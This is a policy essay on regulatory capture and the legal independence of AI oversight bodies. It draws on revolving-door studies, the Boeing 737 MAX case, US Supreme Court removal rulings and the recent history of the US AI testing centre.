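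SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work had 28 per cent higher damages. They were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. deHaan and colleagues infer that law firms want to hire lawyers who have proved they can win, which gives ambitious lawyers a reason to be aggressive.

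Some results pointed the other way, with enforcement weaker on a few measures when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC filed. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group POGO, told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that his group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". A lawyer could do a future employer's client a much bigger favour by never opening a case. deHaan and colleagues could not observe this, though they found no difference in cases with heavy press coverage, where dropping the matter quietly would have been hard.

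On this evidence, the SEC lawyers do not meet the second part of the test, because policy did not on average move towards the industry. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes effects that vary between agencies. The difference between patents and securities may be due to who sees the work. Law firms can read about a prosecutor's victory in the newspaper, whereas a patent examiner decides alone, under a supervisor whose approval is mostly a formality. The firm that benefits from an examiner's generous decision is the only one likely to notice it.

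If that explanation is right, a tester at an AI institute whose published report exposes a dangerous flaw is also advertising a skill that developers pay for. If the report goes only to the developer, the tester's position is more like the patent examiner's.

### Leniency without capture

A regulator can be too soft on an industry for reasons that have little to do with the industry's efforts. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studies this by comparing the ratings that federal and state supervisors give the same American banks. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both use the same rules to rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). The timetable does not depend on the bank's health, so any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the supervisors.

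Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors were about twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade the same bank, and state supervisors partly reversed the downgrades when they next examined the bank. States whose supervisors were most lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money. When the gap between the two ratings of a bank was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40 per cent more likely to end up in severe trouble. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble.

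Most of the tests supported explanations other than capture, although the pattern resembles it. The gap grew by about half when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state supervisors were trying to protect local jobs. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. States where many examiners went on to work in finance were stricter, the opposite of what would be expected if supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Agarwal and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the later versions do not support this.

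The measure of job moves is crude because it relies on career histories that former examiners posted online, and Agarwal and colleagues also use it as a sign of how good the examiners were. State supervisors were especially lenient towards large banks, which could reflect industry influence, since these supervisors are funded by bank fees that rise with a bank's size. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily switch to another supervisor, which could also explain the leniency. The case meets the first two parts of the test reasonably well but fails the third.

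An AI institute might treat a developer leniently because it employs thousands of local people, even if the developer never lobbies anyone. Rules against conflicts of interest would not prevent this.

### Information and shared outlook

Regulators depend on what companies tell them. One worry is that firms bury regulators in technical material that nobody else has the means to answer. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

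Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow this kind of capture. But they counted the evidence that people supplied, not its effect on the final rules. Companies may also gain more by withholding information, and a count of citations cannot include documents they never hand over. In nine of the interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, experts mentioned companies managing information, for example by disclosing less about OpenAI's GPT-4 than about earlier models.

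Companies can also benefit when regulators adopt the industry's outlook, either because they respect its expertise or because they have spent their careers in it. In seven of the interviews, experts mentioned the status of AI executives. One said that companies present engineers, "the builders", as the only people who understand AI well enough to judge its risks. None of the experts thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, although researchers have suggested that this happened in finance.

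Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a shared outlook rarely counts as capture. An official who sincerely believes that strict rules would be a mistake may have been persuaded by the industry, or may be right. There is also some evidence against the simplest version of the theory. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had worked for private law firms got similar results to other SEC lawyers.

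### Delegated inspection: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do all the work. Until the 2000s, the FAA chose these employees and they reported to it. Under a newer system, Boeing selected and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

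The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far as first planned.

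Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had given the FAA group that decided on training a misleading account of what MCAS, a flight-control feature, could do. The group left MCAS out of its report, and many pilots did not know it existed. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and five months after the first crash an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

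Of these cases, the decision on pilot training comes closest to meeting the full test. The public interest required pilots to know about a system that could force the plane's nose down. The FAA's decision left them unaware of it and saved Boeing money. Boeing's admission also provides evidence of intent, which is usually missing. A jury later acquitted one of the two Boeing pilots of fraud, but that verdict concerned only his personal guilt.

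One could reasonably object that the FAA was deceived once rather than captured, since Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a consistent or repeated pattern. Investigators for a US House committee found some evidence of such a pattern. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, and Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had sometimes failed to report problems they knew about. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The pattern looks like weak capture, because flying under the FAA's supervision remained very safe by historical standards and would very likely not have been safer without it.

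Boeing had also lobbied for a law that pushed the FAA to delegate even more. Congress passed it weeks before the first crash, too late to affect the approval of the MAX. Congress changed course in 2020, requiring the FAA to approve each person doing delegated work and making it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with them.

AI regulators will probably also be tempted to delegate, because developers already run most of the tests on their own models and employ many of the people who know how. The Boeing case suggests that using a company's engineers is less dangerous than letting the company choose them, manage them and control their communication with the regulator.

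### How far AI companies have got

The 17 expert interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024 give an early picture of how the industry tries to influence American policy. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as arguing that regulation would hand victory to China, in 15 interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 and influence through universities, whose researchers need the industry's money and computers, in 10. These counts show how often experts brought up each method, which may differ from how well it works.

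Most of the experts did not think that US AI policy was captured. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed Stigler's concern that companies use rules to hold back competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out rivals. It adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, could also try to sway a central AI regulator.

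*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the industry's tactics into 27 patterns and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and ways of breaking or getting round existing law. The study is a useful catalogue of attempts at influence, but an executive's complaint about red tape is not in itself evidence of capture, and news articles seldom contain enough evidence to show that such attempts changed policy.

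The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The AI industry has since begun spending on elections, and more officials have moved between government and industry. The table lists some prominent cases and the evidence still needed to show capture in each.

| What happened | What would still have to be shown |
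|---|---|
| Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have covered it | That the lighter rules for open models in the final law harm the public, and that Mistral's lobbying helped cause them |
| Microsoft hired a top aide to the US Senate's majority leader, and was then the only company with two representatives at his first AI forum | That the extra seat, or the aide, changed any policy |
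| Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, entered the 2026 US elections with more than 100 million dollars in pledges | That politicians weakened an oversight body or its powers because of the money |
| Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had set up Britain's AI institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 | That the prospect of such work affected decisions in office, or that the advice later influenced the institute |
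| Ireland made Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, one of its three data protection commissioners in 2025 | That the authority became more lenient towards Meta, and that Meta sought this |

None of these cases meets the test, and most show only that a company had an opportunity to gain influence. Mistral's comes closest, because it is clear what the company wanted and what it did, and the final law gave open models special treatment. But the French government had its own reasons for wanting a national AI champion, and open models benefit researchers and small firms, so it is hard to separate what Mistral achieved from what France would have demanded anyway.

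The appointment to Ireland's data protection authority drew strong criticism because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, which makes that authority the lead supervisor of Meta's data practices for the whole EU. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission. The GDPR bans members from holding incompatible jobs during their term, but the ban does not cover earlier jobs. The Court of Justice's concern with appearances would support the critics, but suspicion is not enough to meet the test for capture. Researchers could apply that test in a few years by comparing the authority's decisions on Meta before and after the appointment with its decisions on other companies.

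Political spending is the hardest of these channels to assess, because it affects an oversight body only indirectly, through the legislature that gives it money and powers. Agarwal and colleagues found a hint of such an effect in banking, where state supervisors were more lenient if the legislature controlled their budgets, but the effect disappeared once the analysis included other factors. AI companies also disagree with each other about regulation. Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York, while Anthropic gave 20 million dollars in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Competing donations make it less likely that one company gets everything it wants, but they do not help the public on questions where all the developers agree, such as how much an outside tester may publish.

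### Cooling-off periods and recusal

A cooling-off period stops former officials from doing certain kinds of work for a set time after they leave. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, was subject to a one-year period when he joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. According to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, it barred him from appearing before the SEC for the firm's clients but left him free to advise behind the scenes. Britain's appointments watchdog put a similar limit on former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who was not to lobby the government for his new employers until two years after leaving office.

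Such rules make it harder for people to exploit their old contacts, but they do little about the leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found before officials leave. A law would have to ban the new job itself to remove that temptation, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding from their results that it should. A ban could put talented people off joining the patent office, and the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder. They cannot tell from their data which effect is larger. deHaan and colleagues also expect that the SEC would have to pay more, or would struggle to attract the best lawyers, if it banned such moves.

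A two-year ban on working in the industry would do more harm in AI. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model or tested one's safeguards before release, and someone kept away for two years may return to find much of their knowledge out of date. An institute that imposed such a ban might protect itself from influence but lose the ability to judge a developer's tests. The banking evidence shows that supervisors can also become lenient because they lack knowledge.

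Recusal is a less burdensome rule. Officials would not work on a company that had recently employed them, and they would have to declare any job talks with a developer and stop working on its models at once. This would suit Ireland, where two other commissioners could handle cases about Meta. But the rule would not prevent officials from favouring possible employers long before job talks begin, as patent examiners did when they were lenient towards firms that might hire them. And because there are only a few leading AI developers, an official who steps aside from one may miss much of the institute's work.

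A government can use worries about industry ties as a reason to remove an official, as the White House did with the head of the American testing centre over past work for Anthropic. It would help to publish, before anyone needs it, a rule that sets out which ties disqualify a candidate, for how long, and whether stepping aside from some cases is enough.

### Disclosure, pay and public advocates

Disclosure is valuable because it lets outsiders detect influence that leaves no other trace. Tabakovic and Wollmann could do their study because the patent office publishes who decided each application and keeps a public list of everyone licensed to file one. An AI institute could publish which staff worked on each evaluation and where they went to work afterwards, perhaps after a delay to protect them from harassment. With a few dozen testers, it would take many years to gather enough data for statistical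 analysis, but journalists could investigate individual cases. Even the patent office, which is unusually open, does not require examiners to record their interviews with law firms, where much of the persuasion may happen.

Better pay makes leaving less attractive, but a government cannot match what a leading AI company offers its best researchers, particularly in shares. Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank supervisors were stricter where training and retention of experienced staff were better, while neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets was clearly related to strictness. This suggests spending some of the money on training and on keeping experienced staff. These are correlations, however, and states that take supervision seriously may train their staff well, retain them and supervise strictly.

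Some American states fund a public advocate, an office that argues for consumers when a regulator hears from a well-financed industry. Many have one for electricity and gas prices, and Texas has one for insurance. The idea is attractive for AI because the regulator could keep its industry contacts as long as it also heard a competent reply. In a related proposal, Wei and colleagues would give civil society independent funding and better access to policymakers.

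An AI advocate would compete with the institutes and the companies for a small pool of technical staff. It might also duplicate work that others do without public money, since universities and civil society groups already cite a lot of research in their comments on American rules. An advocate is most needed in the meetings that these groups cannot attend. With security clearance and a legal right to see unpublished test results, it could challenge a developer's account of a model before release, when an institute may otherwise hear only from the developer.

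## Can the US Congress still protect a regulator from the president?

The US Congress probably could not create an AI commission whose members the president was unable to dismiss at will. In Europe, a government can end a data protection supervisor's term early only on grounds already set out in law. Congress gave many American regulators similar protection for most of the past century by allowing the president to dismiss them only for cause, which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court's reasoning extends to almost any agency that regulates companies.

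### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

Congress set up the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Roosevelt had some reason to think this was lawful, because in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had held that a president could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, and had described the president's power over officials in sweeping terms.

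Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It called the FTC's duties "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning that the commission assisted the courts and Congress and did not exercise the president's own power. Congress later created independent agencies for labour relations, nuclear power, product safety and other fields.

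The Court began to retreat from this reasoning in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). It upheld removal protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, but stopped relying on the "quasi" categories. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the 1935 ruling to new kinds of agency.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused them of no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

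Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the president must be able to dismiss the officials who help carry out the laws. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and these officials use that power on the president's behalf. If the president can dismiss them, voters know whom to blame for what they do. Roberts cited the First Congress, which in 1789 deleted a clause that let the president dismiss the secretary of foreign affairs, because the clause might have implied that the power to dismiss came from Congress. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and the majority counted all of this as executive power. An AI regulator with similar powers would fall under the same rule.

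The EU Court of Justice rejected much the same argument from Germany, partly because parliament could hold regulators to account. Roberts instead saw the legislature's influence as part of the problem. He argued that agencies insulated from the president often just become more subservient to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Constitution does not mention removal, and in Sotomayor's reading the 1789 debate settled that the president could dismiss officials but not whether Congress could limit the reasons. More than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions since 1935. Presidents also kept other means of control, such as choosing the FTC's chair, influencing its budget and dismissing commissioners for misconduct.

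The dissent is strongest on the practical consequences. Rules on party balance and long terms offer little protection if a president can dismiss every commissioner from the other party, and the FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled. The majority's case for accountability is also weaker for technical work that few people see. Voters judge a president on many issues at once, so a suppressed test of an AI model is unlikely to decide an election, even if voters hear about it.

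Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and that the president now controls all three powers. A company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from another and prosecution by a third. An AI developer that quarrelled with a president could face the same risk even if no agency had been set up specifically to regulate AI.

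The Court did not decide whether its ruling extends to lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Older rulings let Congress protect some "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, and a head of AI testing inside a department might qualify. But *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, argues that the decision effectively overruled other precedents besides *Humphrey's Executor*, so a new statute that relied on them would be risky.

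### Why Lisa Cook kept her job

Lisa Cook's term as a governor of the Federal Reserve runs until 2038. In August 2025 Trump announced he was dismissing her for cause because she might have made false statements in mortgage documents before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

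The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as the FTC ruling, refused by five votes to four. The Court held that:

- judges can review whether the president had cause, and can keep a governor in office while they do so;
- before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and allow time for a reply, which Trump had not done;
- "cause" requires something substantial, judged partly by how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job;
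- the Constitution permits this protection for the Federal Reserve.

The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or whether they would justify her dismissal. The lower courts still have to consider both questions, and Trump could try again to dismiss her after giving her a hearing.

Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, based the exception on history. The national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 were partly owned by the government but largely run by directors who answered to private shareholders. The president appointed only 5 of the 25 directors of the 1816 bank. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the 1791 bank, feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

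He also gave a reason that would apply to any regulator. If a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would have that in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote". The EU Court of Justice calls this "prior compliance". American and European law now both give central bankers unusually strong protection, but European law also gives privacy regulators much of that protection.

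The history does not fully explain why other agencies should be treated differently from the Federal Reserve. When the Court temporarily let Trump remove members of two other agencies in 2025, it called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Kagan replied that the bank's independence rested on the same constitutional foundations as theirs, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two June rulings. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The other three justices who voted for Cook also thought the FTC deserved protection.

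### Could an AI regulator fit the exception?

One argument for extending the exception to AI oversight is that it would serve the same purpose there, since governments may be as tempted to break their promises as they are in monetary policy. Roberts accepted that the founders' approach to banking can take a new form in a more complex economy. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might judge protections for other officials by whether similar institutions existed in the country's early years. Congress could also copy the Federal Reserve's unusual structure by creating regional bodies partly owned by the industry, but this would make the regulator more dependent on AI companies.

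The argument against applying the exception to an AI regulator is stronger. The exception depends on a history of independent banking, and AI supervision has no close precedent from 1791. A regulator that licensed models, wrote safety rules and fined developers would be exercising powers that the Court placed in "the heartland of executive power".

Congress might try to avoid the problem by giving the Federal Reserve some authority over AI, perhaps over models that banks use. Sotomayor asked what would happen if Congress gave the Fed functions beyond its historical role, and the majority did not answer. The less those functions had to do with banking, the easier it would be to argue that the Fed's protection should not cover them. Congress would then be risking the independence of monetary policy to protect AI oversight, which seems like a bad trade.

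### Presidential control of AI testing

No independent commission supervised advanced AI models in the United States when the Court ruled. On 2 June 2026 Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that he had withdrawn a similar draft in May over concerns that it would harm American competitiveness.

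The order required officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

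The president holds almost all the control over this arrangement. The officials who run it answer to him, the benchmarks are secret, and he can rewrite the order without asking Congress. The order gives no one rights they can enforce against the government in court. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was withholding information about how the framework worked.

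The government soon showed that it did not have to rely on developers' consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

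The withdrawal is evidence that political control does not always make oversight lenient. A president can act quickly and forcefully against a developer, and an independent commission might have taken longer. But the same discretion lets a president favour one developer over another or reverse a decision for reasons unrelated to safety. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review, which makes such favouritism hard to detect or challenge.

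The Commerce Department has always answered to the president, so it did not need the Slaughter ruling to do any of this. Congress can take away the department's power to withdraw models, but because of the ruling it probably cannot give that power to a commission whose members the president is not allowed to dismiss.

### Letting judges decide

A president cannot remove federal judges, who normally serve for life. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If that rule also covered export controls, it would have forced the Commerce Department to justify the June withdrawal to a judge.

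Letting a judge decide whether to block a model protects developers from a president who is too eager to block models, but it does little for the public when a president would rather leave a dangerous model on the market. Judges can act only when somebody brings a case, and the Supreme Court treats the government's choice of whether to sue as a core executive power, so Congress cannot give that choice to an official the president doesn't control. Congress could let private citizens sue, but federal courts require a concrete injury, which is hard to show before a model has harmed anyone. The judge would also depend on test results from government staff who may answer to the president.

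The word "imminent" also sets a high bar, because a model could fail a serious safety test without any sign that a catastrophe was close. Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's proposal as weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Congress could also create a specialist AI court. Judges of the US Tax Court serve 15-year terms and are protected from dismissal, but the Slaughter majority left open whether such protection is constitutional. Sotomayor could not see how it would survive the majority's reasoning, which treats decisions by executive tribunals as exercises of executive power. Ordinary federal judges would be a safer choice, even if they know less about AI.

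### Reports and a testing body that works for Congress

Congress can order an agency to publish its test results by a fixed date and send them to legislators. It would then be unlawful for the agency to stop publishing without notice, as happened at the American testing centre. The order would be less effective against a misleading report, because the president could still dismiss the officials who write it. Officials can also withhold material as classified, and individual members of Congress usually cannot sue to obtain it. Congress can enforce the order mainly by refusing money to an agency that does not report.

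Congress can also make it harder for an agency to act on a president's wishes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote that would need minority-party support. These rules could block a politically motivated order against a developer, but they could not make a reluctant commission open an investigation into a developer. A president could also use them to stop an agency from acting, by dismissing enough of its members. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, could not issue decisions for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

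A more secure option is to put the testers under Congress itself. The Slaughter majority said that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and distinguished investigative and informative work from enforcing the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is an existing model. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A similar office for AI testing could examine models and publish its findings.

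Such an office could not legally stop a release or fine a developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. This limit would have little effect on testing and publishing, the two tasks with the strongest case for independence. The office would still need access to models, however, and might have to rely on a congressional subpoena if a developer refused.

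It would also depend on Congress for money. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment. A president may also dispute which officials belong to Congress. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress. The day before, the office had released a draft report finding that some AI training on copyrighted work went beyond fair use. The Supreme Court has allowed Perlmutter to stay while the case continues, but has not decided whether the dismissal was lawful.

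### State regulators

A president cannot dismiss state officials or order them to carry out federal policy. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, enforces it. State laws like these give AI oversight a legal basis outside the federal government, although a state regulator may still face pressure from its own politicians and from an industry that matters to the local economy.

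Congress can override state law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily displace some state AI laws, and Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Without an act of Congress, a president can challenge state laws mainly through the courts. An earlier Trump order created a Justice Department task force for AI litigation, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). The department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.

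States face constitutional limits too. They may not discriminate against businesses from other states or excessively burden interstate trade, and rules that force a developer to publish information can conflict with freedom of speech. States also lack federal agencies' intelligence about foreign attackers, so state regulators are better placed to demand disclosure and punish broken promises than to judge whether a model threatens national security.

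### Private bodies under public supervision

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board is legally a private, non-profit corporation. The SEC appoints its members, and at first could dismiss them only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the president could likewise dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, and held that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. It struck down the protection for board members but allowed the board to keep operating.

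The case shows that Congress cannot avoid the rule on removal by calling a regulator private. The accounting board used government power, so its members counted as government officers. In 2021 the SEC dismissed the board's chair, William Duhnke. Since the Slaughter ruling, the president can almost certainly dismiss the SEC's commissioners, which gives him control over both the SEC and the board.

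An AI body on this model could still have advantages over an ordinary agency. The accounting board collects compulsory fees and can pay its staff far more than the civil service does, although the SEC must approve its budget. Similar arrangements could help an AI body recruit people who understand frontier models, and no developer could withhold its fee.

Congress could keep a private body outside presidential control by giving it no government power, but the body would then have to ask developers for access. The Supreme Court's ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) allows a private organisation to help run a federal programme when a public agency keeps the final decision. The more authority a private AI evaluator receives, the more supervision it needs from officials whom the president can dismiss. Anthropic's bill would have let evaluators work without a licence, so an administration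 could not have punished a critical evaluator by revoking its licence. The administration would also have had no simple way to exclude lenient evaluators.

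## How independent are the government AI institutes in Britain and the United States?

Neither institute has any legal protection from ministers, and neither can make a company hand over a model. The American institute began with a presidential order and the British one with a prime minister's initiative, and no legislature has passed a law to secure either. In 2026, the White House stopped the American institute from publishing most of its results, while the British institute continued to describe faults in the models of companies whose cooperation it needs. This difference results from the two governments' choices, so a British government could impose similar restrictions at any time.

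### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. He also promised that the centre would keep evaluating commercial AI systems.

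The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was expected to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In May 2026 it announced wider testing agreements with companies. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted without explanation the part of its website that described agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

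By October the centre had its third name, CAISSI, because Trump had ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes the rush to comply at NASA. The new name does not reduce anyone's powers, but the government did not need to ask Congress before changing the centre's name or declared purpose, and would not need to ask before closing it.

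If a specialist costs 250,000 dollars a year in salary and overheads, the centre's yearly budget of 10 million dollars would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was the centre's director for four days in April 2026. According to Mitchell, whose sources included the Commerce Department, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

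Some concern about that job would have been reasonable, because Burns would have been judging his recent employer's models. But the department could have kept him away from Anthropic's models and left him in charge of the rest. The reported objection was only to Anthropic, although Burns had also worked for OpenAI. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the two were then in a public dispute. The administration probably objected to this particular company more than to industry ties. That inference depends on press reports, since the department's own account does not mention Anthropic as a reason.

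Fall took over and called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential when he announced the new testing agreements in May. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, which the department's statement to Mitchell in April had not mentioned. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

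Burns and Fall each served for less time than the average Argentine central bank governor, even though those governors tended to leave whenever the government changed. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has little time for the job and, like Burns and Fall, no protection from dismissal.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the original Wall Street Journal report, which described a pause while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409 and its classified testing. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Companies would still submit their models, but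 most of the results would stay secret.

There is a decent case for some secrecy, because an attacker could learn a good deal from a report on which models are best at breaking into a power station, but what the centre published afterwards does not fit this explanation very well. In July it and its British counterpart issued a joint assessment of cyberattacks by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting them. Meanwhile the centre reportedly dropped its findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Those findings would not help a hacker, and the administration had itself told the centre, in its AI Action Plan, to study the question and, "as appropriate", publish the results.

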